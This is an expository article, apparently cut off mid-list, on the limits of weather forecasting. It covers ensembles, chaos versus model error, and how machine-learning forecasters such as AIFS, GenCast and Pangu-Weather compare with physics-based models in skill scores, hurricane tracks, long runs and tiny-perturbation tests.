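Lorenz pointed out in his 1982 paper that a forecaster could beat ECMWF's root-mean-square error at six days by issuing the climate average with a faint random pattern added. For forecasts with weather systems of realistic strength, this means that the anomaly correlation had fallen to roughly 0.5 by day six. Lorenz doubted that any serious modeller would accept the substitute, and he considered the score flawed. He proposed correcting each forecast's average and variance before calculating its error. With this correction, ECMWF's model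 beat the substitute at every range up to ten days.

According to ECMWF's user guide, the single forecast's score now falls to 0.6, a stricter level, at day 8 or 9. The comparison is rough, because Lorenz's figure covers the whole globe in one winter, but it implies a gain of three or four days in 45 years. Meteorologists often quote a gain of about one day per decade. Better models, finer grids and better initial conditions contributed. Satellites made the largest difference in the Southern Hemisphere, where Lorenz had sparse data over large areas of ocean.

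The single forecast has improved by about as much as Lorenz thought a perfect model could achieve if one-day forecasts got no better. It hasn't reached his upper bound, because one-day forecasts have also improved, which has moved the bound further out. In the twin experiments with ECMWF's model, a tenfold smaller initial error kept the correlation above 0.6 until day 13 to 15, which leaves several days to gain.

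### How an ensemble works

An improved forecast still fails at some point, and the date of failure varies from one forecast to the next. From late 1992, ECMWF and the US weather service began to estimate that variation by running the model many times. ECMWF's first ensemble had 33 members. It now has 50 besides the unperturbed forecast, and the US system has 31. (Neural-network forecasters now produce ensembles too.)

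The first job is to choose different starting states that are all consistent with the observations. Adding random noise to the analysis works badly. Over a day or two, a small error $e$ changes approximately as

$$e(\tau)\approx M\,e(0)$$

where the matrix $M$ depends on that day's weather. It stretches errors in a few directions and shrinks them in many others. If only 50 directions in a million grow quickly, a random perturbation puts about 0.005% of its variance into them. The members would stay close together for too long, and users would think the forecast more certain than it was.

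ECMWF's original solution was to compute the perturbations that grow most over the first two days. These are the leading singular vectors of $M$, and the factor by which each one grows is its singular value. In the eight-variable toy atmosphere used in *Model error in weather forecasting* (Orrell, Smith and colleagues, 2001), a perturbation along the leading singular vector grew about fivefold over the period it was optimised for. ECMWF's ensemble uses each pattern twice, once added to the analysis and once subtracted.

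Singular vectors identify the errors that would grow most, but the analysis may not contain those errors. Since 2010, ECMWF has therefore also used an ensemble of data assimilations. It runs the whole assimilation system several times in parallel and gives each copy slightly different observations. If a thermometer is typically wrong by half a degree, each copy receives its reading with a different random error of about that size added. The resulting analyses agree closely where observations are plentiful and differ more over empty stretches of ocean, where the state of the atmosphere is less certain.

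The model is also uncertain, so the members differ in how they run too. One widely used scheme multiplies the combined effect of the parameterizations by $1+r$, where $r$ is a random number that varies smoothly across the map and over time. If the parameterizations give 2 °C of warming a day and $r$ is 0.3 at that place, the member warms by 2.6 °C a day. *Model errors and ensemble forecasting* warns that such changes can make a single forecast worse while improving the probabilities from the whole set.

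Forecasters get those probabilities by counting ensemble members. If 15 of 50 have a gale in the Channel on Friday, the raw probability of a gale is 30%.

They then have to check that the spread is honest. Lorenz used the spread of the members about their mean as the definition of uncertainty in a 2005 study. In a good ensemble the real weather should look like one more member, drawn from the same source as the rest. It follows that, over many forecasts,

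$$\overline{(\text{error of the mean})^2}=\left(1+\frac1N\right)\overline{s^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of members and $s^2$ their variance. With 50 members, the typical error of the mean should exceed the typical spread by only 1%. Another test is to sort the members' temperatures for one place and note where the real temperature falls. It has 51 possible positions, all equally likely, so it should lie outside the whole ensemble about 4% of the time. If it lies outside more often, the spread is too small or the whole ensemble is off course. In 2001, Orrell and colleagues noted that spreads did tend to be too small.

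An ensemble with no skill can pass these tests. For example, fifty past January days picked at random from ERA5 would have a spread that almost exactly matched their error. Forecasters therefore want an ensemble with the smallest spread that still passes.

The spread of an ensemble can warn forecasters that a storm's track is uncertain, as it did for Hurricane Nadine. On 20 September 2012, when Nadine was near the Azores, ECMWF's ensemble split into two groups. In one, the storm reached the Iberian Peninsula, and in the other it turned back over the ocean. The outcome depended on how Nadine would interact with a nearby area of low pressure. A single forecast would have shown only one of the two tracks. The ensemble average would have been worse, because it lay between the groups, where hardly any member placed the storm. Nadine turned back and wandered over the Atlantic until early October.

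For ordinary weather, the average scores better than any one member. If the real weather is like another member, a single member's error is $\sqrt2$ times the error of a large ensemble's mean. That is why ECMWF's ensemble average stays useful a day or two longer than its single forecast. The gain comes partly from blurring whatever the members disagree about, so storms in the average weaken with lead time, much as they do in the substitute forecast that Lorenz thought no modeller would accept.

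The members of one ensemble also share most of their model's faults, so agreement between them doesn't prove the forecast right. *Model error in weather and climate forecasting* (Allen, Kettleborough and Stainforth) opens with Wittgenstein's image of a person who buys extra copies of the morning paper to make sure its news is true. Comparing ensembles from different centres partly addresses the problem. *TIGGE at 20* (Lock, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared archive that has collected ensembles from 13 forecasting centres since October 2006. The centres use different models, assimilation methods and ways of representing uncertainty. Researchers can therefore see where the ensembles disagree and test whether combining them improves the forecast, but they can't rule out an error common to all 13.

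### Skill after two weeks

Ensembles retain some skill after individual forecasts have become useless. Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) found that, for the weather at a given place and moment, ECMWF's ensemble gave better probabilities than the climate record up to about 16 to 23 days ahead, depending on the variable. It kept this advantage longer for averages over large areas and several days.

This is a much lower standard than a correlation of 0.6. A forecast that shifts the odds of a cold day from 50% to 53% beats the climate record if the shift is right often enough, so the result doesn't contradict a practical limit of about ten days for placing highs and lows on a map.

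Averaging helps because unpredictable daily changes partly cancel. Suppose the ocean makes a certain week 1 °C warmer than normal, and the daily weather varies at random by 4 °C. On any one day, the ocean's effect is a quarter of the random variation. In a seven-day average, the random variation falls to $4/\sqrt7\approx1.5$ °C, and the ocean's effect is about two-thirds of it. Real days resemble their neighbours, so the actual benefit is smaller. In 1982, Lorenz recommended that forecasts for a month or more ahead be confined to averages and similar statistics.

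Some states of the atmosphere also allow longer forecasts than others. Lorenz saw this in 1965 in a model with 28 variables. Small errors doubled in about four days on average, but the rate depended strongly on the weather pattern. *On the state-dependent predictability horizon in dynamical and AI forecasts* (Berner, Jaye and colleagues, 2026) examines hindcasts of temperature near the ground several weeks ahead. In some regions, skill was significantly higher during El Niño or La Niña, the warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific. It was also higher during certain phases of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a belt of tropical storms that moves slowly eastward around the globe.

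The physical reason is that heating by tropical storms disturbs the air above, and in winter the strong jet stream can carry the disturbance a long way as a train of waves. Those waves make warm or cold spells more likely at particular places downstream, such as parts of North America. Meteorologists call periods when this happens "windows of opportunity". Averaging a score over the whole globe and every date hides them, and Berner and colleagues conclude that skill in a particular region may be higher than such averages.

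### Chaos or a faulty model?

A forecast can go wrong because of an error in the initial condition, which chaos then amplifies, or because of an error in the model. The source of the error affects where forecasters should spend money. It also affects what they can learn about the model's mechanism from the failure, since an error that comes from the initial condition is not evidence against the equations.

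Smith (2000), in *Disentangling Uncertainty and Error*, argued that chaos alone sets no advance limit on prediction. With a perfect model, a forecaster could calculate how accurate the initial condition had to be and use an ensemble to state the uncertainty honestly. This argument holds for a system like Lorenz's 1963 equations, but it fails if the atmosphere has a finite intrinsic limit, because no achievable accuracy would then extend forecasts past that limit. Smith was mainly criticizing the habit of blaming chaos for errors that come from the model, though.

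Orrell and colleagues tried to measure the model's share of forecast error. They started a six-hour forecast from an analysis, recorded its error against the analysis six hours later, restarted the model from that later analysis, and repeated this for a day. For the second and third days they did the same with 24-hour forecasts. They called the vector sum of these errors the drift. Because the model keeps restarting from an analysis, chaos has little time to amplify errors, so the drift should mostly reflect faults in the model. They measured errors using total energy, a combination of wind and temperature, throughout the atmosphere north of 30 degrees.

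ECMWF's model drifted by 315 units in an average day. The errors of successive days pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine of $c=0.081$ between them, so they added up like the steps of a random walk:

$$d(n)=315\sqrt{n(1+2c)-2c}$$

The curve gives an error of about 574 units after three days, and the actual forecast errors followed it closely up to that point. They grew fast at first and then more slowly, whereas chaotic growth should have sped up. The conclusion was that model error dominates for about the first 72 hours.

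They also asked whether a better initial condition could have compensated. A forecast "shadows" the analysis if it starts near it and stays within a fixed distance of it. They derived a rule that, for drift in no special direction, this distance must be at least about half the drift. ECMWF's ensemble perturbations were typically 45 units in size, which allows a drift of 90 units, and the model exceeded that in about four hours. By this estimate, if the members of an ensemble differed only in their starting states, none could be expected to stay within 45 units of the analysis for longer. They proposed searching directly for forecasts that shadow the analysis, and researchers have since done so with neural networks.

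Errors in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface double in 1.5 days or less, fast enough for chaos to account for most of the forecast error. Orrell argued that chaos only appears to dominate because of the choice of variable. He built a toy atmosphere with eight large, slow variables (like the height field) and 32 small, fast ones (like local winds), and put most of the model error into the fast ones. When he applied Lorenz's 1982 method of comparing forecasts that start a day apart, errors in the slow variables appeared to double in just under two days. But when he perturbed only the slow variables, their errors barely grew. The apparent chaos was mostly error spreading from the fast variables, where a day of model error had already built up.

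This is a good objection to reading a doubling time straight off the height field, but it shows less about the atmosphere, because Orrell chose where the toy model's errors would be. The total error could also rise fast and then slow down because small-scale errors grow very quickly and then saturate, as in Lorenz's 1969 theory. Orrell thought this unlikely, because the close fit to a random walk would then be a coincidence, and the drift should have depended on whether he restarted the model every 6 hours or every 24, which it hardly did.

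Orrell and colleagues also measured everything against analyses, which contain errors of their own. Privé and Errico (2013), in *The role of model and initial condition error in numerical weather forecasting*, avoided this problem by letting a version of ECMWF's model run freely for 13 months and treating the result as the true weather. They then simulated the readings that balloons, satellites and other instruments would have taken of that weather, and fed them to NASA's forecasting system, which uses a different model. Because they knew the true weather exactly, they could calculate every error.

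Perfectly accurate instruments hardly improved the forecasts after the first day. A dense, error-free network of balloons over the whole globe cut the errors in the initial condition by more than half, but extended useful forecasts by only about 24 hours outside the tropics and two to three days within them. In a second artificial world, NASA's own model produced both the "true" weather and the forecasts, so the forecasting model was perfect. With ordinary, error-prone instruments, this extended useful forecasts by about two days outside the tropics and more than three within them.

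These results support Orrell's side, with two qualifications. The "model error" was the difference between two weather models, which could be larger or smaller than the difference between either one and the real atmosphere. Part of the benefit of a perfect model also came from a better initial condition, because data assimilation uses the model. Privé and Errico found that with a realistic observing network, the analysis kept much of the model's systematic error.

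Chaos still had a large part in what happened next. Between days 2 and 4, errors outside the tropics doubled every 2.0 to 2.8 days in all five of their experiments, with or without model error. They explain this with a simple equation for an error $x$ that grows at rate $\lambda$ while the model adds new error at a constant rate $f$:

$$x(t)=x(0)\,e^{\lambda t}+\frac{f}{\lambda}\left(e^{\lambda t}-1\right)$$

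Suppose $x(0)=1$, $\lambda=0.3$ per day and $f=0.5$ per day. After one day, the initial error contributes 1.35 and the model error 0.58. After five days they contribute 4.5 and 5.8, and both are growing at nearly the same rate. By then the faulty model behaves much like a perfect model that started with an extra error of $f/\lambda$, so we can't tell from the growth curve at longer range which source was responsible. Asking whether chaos or the model caused the failure is partly the wrong question, because chaos amplifies both errors. NOAA's *Study showing how small errors in observations and models can impact predictability* reports a similar result for a very simple chaotic system, in which small changes to the equations limited prediction about as much as small changes to the starting state.

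Researchers can separate the two sources of error in real forecasts by exchanging initial conditions between models. *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations* compared the ECMWF and US systems with a third model, which ran from each centre's initial conditions in turn. The initial conditions accounted for most of the difference in average error between the systems, while the model mattered more for systematic errors, those that recur in the same direction. Over Europe, forecasts that shared an initial condition tended to be poor on the same days, whereas over the United States this happened with forecasts that shared a model, possibly because the models treat the drag of the Rocky Mountains differently. The comparison probably understates the model's share of the error because it can't detect faults common to all the models.

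## Machine-learning forecasters in daily service

Orrell and colleagues argue that faults in the physics-based model account for much of the error in the first few days of a forecast. Modellers usually have to find the physical cause of such a fault before they can correct it. A neural network fitted to past weather can learn to avoid the same error without anyone knowing the cause. ECMWF put such a network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into daily service on 25 February 2025, alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). ECMWF reports that AIFS errors are typically 5–15% lower than IFS errors in the medium range (up to about 15 days).

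### Training on one step, then on many

Most of these networks take the atmosphere's state now, and often its state six hours ago, and return its state six hours from now. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the step as

$$\hat x(t+\Delta t)=x(t)+f_\theta\big(x(t),\,x(t-\Delta t)\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network and $\theta$ its adjustable numbers. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, works this way, and so does AIFS. A physics-based model's time step has the same form, the current state plus a change, but it covers only a few minutes. The network has to produce six hours of change at once. Air moving at 10 metres per second travels 216 km in that time, or about seven boxes of a 30 km grid, so the network must learn to use information from well upwind.

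*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes how ECMWF trained the ensemble version of AIFS, which has 229 million adjustable numbers. The computer takes a date from ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, gives the network the weather at that time and six hours earlier, and compares the network's output with the weather six hours later. It then works out how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the error, and changes them all slightly to reduce it. The first stage of training repeats this 300,000 times, using 16 examples each time.

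A longer forecast requires a rollout, in which the network receives its own output as the next input. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. A network trained only on real weather may handle its own slightly wrong output badly, so the later stages of training also use rollouts, first of two steps and then of up to 12, or three days. The adjustments then account for how an error in the first step affects the twelfth. In the last stage, the network trains on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2023, because its daily forecasts start from such analyses. Training the 30 km version took about a week on 128 graphics processors.

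A network that predicts a change rather than a whole state has to move a storm by subtracting it from its old position and adding it at the new one. If the subtraction is slightly off, a faint residue stays behind, and the network processes it as weather at the next step. Lang and colleagues reduce this problem by smoothing the old state onto a much coarser grid before adding the change.

### Why squared error blurs a forecast

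GraphCast and the single-forecast version of AIFS learned by minimising squared error, which favours blurred forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a low 20 hPa deep is equally likely to be at either of two places tomorrow. A network that forecasts 10 hPa at both will be wrong by 10 at each, for a mean squared error of 100. If it instead forecasts 20 hPa at one place and zero at the other, half the time it will be exactly right, with an error of zero. The other half, it will be wrong by 20 at both places, with a mean squared error of 400, so the average is 200.

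The general rule is that, for a forecast $x$ of an uncertain quantity $y$ with mean $\bar y$,

$$\overline{(x-y)^2}=\operatorname{var}(y)+(x-\bar y)^2$$

When a model is trained on squared error, its best forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes, even if that mean could never occur. Training on absolute error favours the median instead, which can be worse. If a low-pressure system is equally likely to form in any of three separate places, each place has no low two-thirds of the time, so the forecast with the smallest expected absolute error shows no low anywhere.

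Positions become less certain with time, so the blurring increases during a forecast. Lang and colleagues show that the single-forecast AIFS loses fine detail in the wind between day 1 and day 10, while the IFS keeps it. According to ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, this smoothing generally improves global accuracy scores and helps with cyclone tracks, but it makes extremes too weak. Part of such a network's lead over a physics-based model therefore comes from weakening uncertain storms, which any forecaster could do to improve their scores.

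Running several networks that produce blurred forecasts together doesn't make a good ensemble, because each network has already averaged away much of the uncertainty that the ensemble's spread should show. Lang and colleagues report that the spread is usually too small.

### Diffusion and the continuous ranked probability score

Google DeepMind's GenCast keeps its forecasts sharp with diffusion, a method better known from image generators. In training, the computer adds random noise to the true next state, and the network learns to remove it, given the current weather. To make a forecast, GenCast starts from pure noise and removes it in stages. In the example of the two lows, its best guess at the first stage is still a low of 10 hPa at both places. But the remaining noise looks slightly more like a low at one of them, so the next guess has a deeper low there, and the final stage produces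 a single low of 20 hPa. Different starting noise can put it at the other place. Each forecast step requires running the network many times, which makes diffusion relatively slow.

ECMWF's ensemble network, AIFS ENS, produces each member directly and gets its sharpness from a different training score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an ensemble of $M$ members $x_i$ and an outcome $y$,

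$$\text{CRPS}=\frac1M\sum_{i}|x_i-y|\;-\;\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i<k}|x_i-x_k|$$

The left-hand term is the members' average distance from what happened. The right-hand term, which counts each pair of members once, subtracts half the members' average distance from each other, so disagreement among them lowers the score. A lower score is better. If every member forecasts 10 hPa at both places, the score at each place is 10. If every member puts the low at the same place, the score is equally likely to be 0 or 20, which also averages 10. If half the members put it at one place and half at the other, the left-hand term is 10, the right-hand term is 5, and the score is 5 whatever happens. The network therefore scores best when each member is sharp and the members differ as much as the real possibilities do.

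ECMWF feeds random numbers into the network at every step to make the members differ. Training uses only two or four members at a time, and with so few, the ordinary formula favours too little spread. Replacing $M^2$ with $M(M-1)$ corrects this, but then if all the members but one match the outcome exactly, the last can take any value without affecting the score. Lang and colleagues prevent this by mixing 95% of the corrected formula with 5% of the original. The resulting members show no visible blurring after ten days.

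But the CRPS usually scores each place separately, and Beucler and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee realistic patterns. Suppose a quarter of the members have a low at both places, a quarter at neither, and a quarter at each place alone. Each place still has a low in half the members, so the score remains 5, even though half the maps are impossible.

### A physics-based solver with a learned part

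NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google, keeps the equations for large-scale air motion and uses a neural network for the processes that a physics-based model would parameterize. Its developers wrote the equation solver so that the computer can trace forecast errors back through the physics to the network's weights. This let them train the network to improve the whole model's forecasts, instead of fitting a cloud formula on its own and hoping that it works with the rest of the model.

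In the terms used here, NeuralGCM, like an ordinary physics-based model, is a simulation with an emulation inside it, but its fitted part is much larger. Keeping the equations of motion hasn't made it reliably stable. According to *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), only 22 of 37 starting states gave stable 40-year runs.

### Forecast scores in 2025 and 2026

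ECMWF added AIFS ENS to its daily service on 1 July 2025 and upgraded it on 12 May 2026. Both versions of AIFS beat their IFS counterparts on most variables, near the ground and higher up. For rain and snow, the improvement is about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra lead time. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* (2026), the paper on its latest global model, calls the gap between ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and the machine-learning models "generally quite large".

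*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compares wind forecasts from the two ECMWF ensembles with measurements at weather stations, which avoids favouring networks trained on analyses. The differences between the ensembles shrank substantially after a simple statistical correction removed each one's systematic errors. The remaining differences were significant only at short range and, in some cases, on days 14 and 15.

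The US weather service followed on 17 December 2025 with a single forecast, an ensemble of 31 members and a hybrid ensemble. The single forecast, AIGFS, uses up to 99.7% less computing than the physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS) and has significantly smaller cyclone track errors at longer range, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) calls it an emulator of the GFS, made by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model. It can't be an emulator in the strict statistical sense, because a perfect copy of the GFS would have the same track errors.

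Published descriptions of the 31-member ensemble differ. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that its skill is comparable to that of the physics-based ensemble, using 9% of the computing. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *NOAA Deploys New AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that it extends skill by 18 to 24 hours. The hybrid, which combines the two ensembles, consistently beat both in initial tests. Combining forecasts helps most when their errors differ, so this is some evidence that the network isn't simply repeating the physics-based model's mistakes.

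### Two hurricane seasons

Forecasting a tropical cyclone's track takes rather different abilities from forecasting its intensity. The track depends mostly on large-scale winds, while the intensity depends on a core that may be only tens of kilometres across. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the US National Hurricane Center's results for 2025, the first season in which its forecasters used machine-learning models in real time. The table shows some of the report's average errors, converted to metric units. Within each ocean basin and lead time, every row covers the same set of forecasts.

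| Forecast | Atlantic track, day 3 / day 5 (km) | East Pacific track, day 3 / day 5 (km) | Atlantic peak wind, day 3 (m/s) | East Pacific peak wind, day 3 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind ensemble mean | 123 / 321 | 84 / 162 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Hurricane Center's official forecast | 151 / 312 | 97 / 207 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 190 / 323 | 131 / 252 | 15.2 | 10.4 |
| US GFS physics-based model | 238 / 671 | 145 / 295 | 13.3 | 8.8 |
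| US regional hurricane model (HAFS-A) | 198 / 334 | 158 / 302 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Baseline from past storms and recent behaviour | 544 / 794 | 428 / 748 | 15.9 | 9.9 |

DeepMind's three-day track error in the Atlantic was 18% below the official forecast's and about half that of the GFS. At day 5, the official forecast was slightly more accurate than DeepMind's, and ECMWF's physics-based model was nearly as accurate. These day-5 averages rest on only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms. The official forecasters could also consult DeepMind's output, so their forecast is not an independent comparison.

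AIFS also forecasts tracks much better than the IFS, but it makes storms too weak, probably because of its training data. Beucler and colleagues note that ERA5 itself has errors in cyclone intensity. DeepMind trained its cyclone model on a database of historical storms as well as on global analyses, according to an abstract quoted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a small statistical correction for AIFS. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that the correction cut the intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. So AIFS's large-scale forecast already contained much of the information needed to predict intensity, even though its storms were too weak. ECMWF's physics-based model did no better than the baseline on East Pacific wind, so a coarse model can also get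 intensity wrong when its equations are right.

DeepMind led again in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day track errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were as much as 30% below the official forecast's, and its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. Little of the year's evidence came from the Atlantic, where NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms, of which only Isaias became a hurricane.

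Isaias struck Destin, Florida, in October. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that the physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and the US put the landfall too far west and at least a day late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's forecast had the timing right to within a few hours. AIFS ENS and the new US ensemble were between the two in accuracy. One storm can't establish how large the usual gap is, but the machine-learning ensembles ranked in much the same order as in the wider statistics.

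### Forecasts up to six weeks ahead

On 4 December 2026, ECMWF announced experimental real-time forecasts from AIFS-SUBS, a version of AIFS for predicting two to six weeks ahead. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, lengthened the time step from 6 hours to 24, so a six-week forecast takes 42 steps instead of 168 and errors have fewer chances to build up. The network therefore receives data for only one time of day and can't represent the difference between day and night. It uses a grid of about 100 km and has added levels in the stratosphere, where winter disturbances can affect the weather below for weeks.

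A single year contains too few such events for a fair test, so ECMWF withheld 2007–2011 from training. AIFS-SUBS about matched the IFS on those years from week two to week six, with smaller systematic errors. Its forecasts of the tropical storm activity of the Madden–Julian Oscillation kept a correlation with reality above 0.5 for 33 days, compared with 25 for the IFS. Schloer and colleagues warn that five years contain few independent episodes, and that the network had trained on years before and after them. A competition provided a stricter test, with 29 weeks of live forecasts from August 2025 to February 2026. A version trained only on ERA5 scored about the same as the IFS three and four weeks ahead.

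These scores do not extend the two- to three-week limit on forecasting individual weather systems, because they are for weekly averages and slow, large-scale patterns, which can stay predictable for longer. For example, Snell's announcement *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) gives a forecast of about 1 °C above normal for most of Europe in Christmas week 2026, and explains that this indicates a shift in the odds. The IFS includes an ocean model and the AIFS-SUBS model does not, so their equal scores at a range where the ocean matters are a clear case of different mechanisms producing similar outputs.

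AIFS-SUBS also uses about 200 times less energy per forecast than the IFS, though part of the saving comes from its coarser grid and from having 18 levels instead of 137. ECMWF could use the saving to run ensembles of around 1,000 members.

### What the networks take from physics-based models

Machine-learning forecasters still depend on physics-based models for their training data and for the initial conditions of their daily forecasts. AIFS ENS, for example, starts its members from the perturbed states that ECMWF prepares for its physics-based ensemble. Beucler and colleagues conclude that if physics-based modelling deteriorated, the machine-learning forecasters' training data and initial conditions would too.

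WeatherNext 3 reduces this dependence by adding recent satellite images to its inputs and station measurements to its training targets. *WeatherNext 3* reports significantly lower errors in temperature and humidity at stations that the network had not trained on.

ECMWF's AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction) goes further and uses no analysis or reanalysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the real-time prototype. The network, a version of AIFS trained only on gridded observations, takes in the latest 30 hours of measurements in five six-hour windows and builds an internal representation of the atmosphere's state. It then predicts what the instruments will measure next. It must handle late and missing data, and so far it uses only some of the available instruments. A forecast can be ready within minutes of the latest observations.

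AI-DOP matters for the question of mechanism because its skill can't come from imitating the atmosphere in ERA5. ECMWF reports skilful medium-range forecasts in experiments on past cases, so a network can apparently learn a good deal from measurements alone about how weather evolves. Some physics still enters through the observations. Satellite winds, for example, come from tracking clouds, and estimating a cloud's height usually requires a temperature profile from a weather model.

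### Two-year runs

Lehmann and colleagues ran eight networks for two years each, or 2,920 six-hour steps, far beyond their intended range. Four blew up, meaning the highest or lowest values somewhere on the map began to grow exponentially. FourCastNet lasted 10 to 12 days and GraphCast 10 to 15 months, depending on the variable. In AIFS, the height of the 500-hectopascal surface blew up near the poles after three weeks, while several other variables lasted the full two years. Pangu-Weather stayed within bounds but after some months settled into a fixed state without seasons, probably because it doesn't receive the date as an input. Microsoft's Aurora and Nvidia's SFNO did best, producing realistic seasons near the surface for the full two years.

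GraphCast and AIFS first produced too much energy at small scales, and the error then spread to larger ones. Both models predict changes in the weather rather than its whole state. Lehmann and colleagues trained small versions of Aurora and SFNO and found that predicting whole states was one of the conditions for realistic long runs. This fits the explanation that models predicting changes erase old weather imperfectly, and the residues build up.

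The stable networks weren't replaying old weather. A replayed map would be much closer to one day in the training data than to any other, but for each map in a long run, the nearest and second-nearest days were about equally far away. Runs of Aurora and SFNO that started from different random noise also produced different weather, although the upper-air variables varied only about a third as much as in the training data.

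Aurora could produce realistic weather even when it started from a picture of a cat. This is only weak evidence of a flaw, since Lorenz's 1963 equations also draw distant starting states onto the two spirals. Lehmann and colleagues found stronger evidence when they gave Aurora and AIFS the real weather of 1 January but labelled it 1 June. Within days, the forecast temperatures moved towards June values. In the real atmosphere, summer sunshine would take much longer to warm a wintry continent and the sea around it. The networks had apparently learned to use the date as a shortcut, because June dates always came with June temperatures in their training data.

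### What skill scores can show about mechanism

A Michigan Public (2025) report on the 2025 hurricane season said that models like DeepMind's "don't know anything about physics". That is true of what the developers put in, but it is a much stronger claim when applied to what the networks have learned. Their scores are evidence against the simplest version of that claim, which is that they only look up similar past days. They forecast weather from after the training period well, and a few decades of records contain no close match for a whole hemisphere. A network that places highs and lows correctly a week ahead must have learned some general rule for how they move and develop.

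A network can outscore a physics-based model without having learned a rule that is closer to the atmosphere's mechanism. It can score better because it blurs uncertain storms or because it has learned to avoid a systematic error in the IFS. An ensemble trained on the CRPS gains nothing from blurring, so its lead is better evidence of real forecasting ability, but that lead could still come from correcting systematic errors.

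Average scores also reveal little about behaviour that is rare or barely affects them, such as the growth of tiny disturbances or the handling of record-breaking storms. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that skilful networks can forecast negative rainfall or fail to conserve the mass of the air. A forecast of −0.1 mm on a dry day, for example, adds almost nothing to the error.

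Lehmann and colleagues found that a network can do well on the usual one-step test and still fail in a long run. They retrained their small SFNO without its skip connection, a shortcut that carries the input directly to the output. Its one-step error rose by only about 5%, but in a long run it lost the seasonal cycle of surface temperature after 78 days. Removing the corresponding shortcuts from the small Aurora raised its error by about 11%, and it lost the cycle after eight days.

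## Tiny-perturbation tests on trained weather models

Researchers can test how a network responds to a very small disturbance by repeating the twin experiments with the network in place of the physics-based model. The test is demanding because the training data contain no direct example of how such a disturbance should evolve. No two days in ERA5 are nearly alike over a whole hemisphere.

### The 2023 test of Pangu-Weather

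*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) compared Huawei's Pangu-Weather with the physics-based model ICON. Pangu-Weather was one of the first neural networks to score slightly better than ECMWF's physics-based model. The paper's data notes list five experiments, each a five-member ensemble run for three days from 26 June 2021. One Pangu ensemble and one ICON ensemble started with differences between members as large as ECMWF's estimate of its own analysis error. Another Pangu ensemble and two ICON ensembles, one at low resolution and one at high, started with differences a thousandth of that size.

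Pangu and ICON broadly agreed when the differences in starting conditions were of ordinary size. When the differences were tiny, ICON's forecasts diverged very fast at first, but Pangu's didn't. Pangu's behaviour therefore implied that the weather has no intrinsic limit of predictability.

Pangu consists of four networks, with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. A forecast uses the longest steps that fit, so a 31-hour forecast takes one 24-hour step, one 6-hour step and one 1-hour step. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, point out that in the 2023 results the difference kinetic energy (DKE) dropped when the forecast switched between networks, most of all when it switched to the 24-hour network. The members could therefore be closer together at hour 24 than at hour 23, although nothing in the weather had caused this.

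### Six networks and six signs

In their 2026 study, Selz and Craig extended the test to six machine-learning models: Pangu, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and the hybrid NeuralGCM. This time they used only Pangu's 6-hour and 24-hour networks. The models differ greatly in design and size. Aurora, for example, has 1.3 billion parameters, while NeuralGCM has 31 million.

All the ensembles again had five members and started on 26 June 2021, a date Selz and Craig chose because there were strong thunderstorms over North America. They scaled the differences between members from ECMWF's ensemble of data assimilations down to 0.1% of their normal size. A wind uncertainty of 1 metre per second became 1 millimetre per second, and the DKE, which depends on the square of the wind differences, started at a millionth of its normal value. They gave every GenCast member the same random noise, because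 different noise for each member would have swamped such small differences.

ICON ran on grids of 2.5, 20, 40 and 80 km. The finest grid simulates thunderstorms directly and served as the main reference. The coarse grids were a control for smoothness. Most of the networks use a grid of about 28 km, but their wind maps contain much less fine detail than that grid could hold, and this smoothness alone might stop tiny errors from growing. ICON on the 80 km grid is about as smooth as most of the networks, so if it still showed the butterfly effect, smoothness couldn't be the whole reason for a network's failure to show it.

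From the three stages of error growth found in earlier twin experiments, Selz and Craig derived six signs of the butterfly effect:

1. Tiny differences grow much faster at first than ordinary ones do. Selz and Craig measured the growth of DKE over 12 hours, using the wind about 9 km up.
2. The differences appear where rain is falling, because condensation drives their growth. The measure compares rainfall in the quarter of the map where the members differ most with rainfall in the quarter where they differ least.
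3. The map of differences looks unlike the one from an ordinary ensemble, whose members diverge mainly along large weather systems.
4. After 12 hours, the differences are largest at the smallest scales the model can properly represent. In the starting states they were largest at about 500 km.
5. Most of the growth comes from the divergent wind, meaning air that spreads apart or flows together, as it does at the top of a thunderstorm. The rest of the wind, which circles around highs and lows, contributes less.
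6. Predictability has a limit, so cutting the initial error further adds less and less time.

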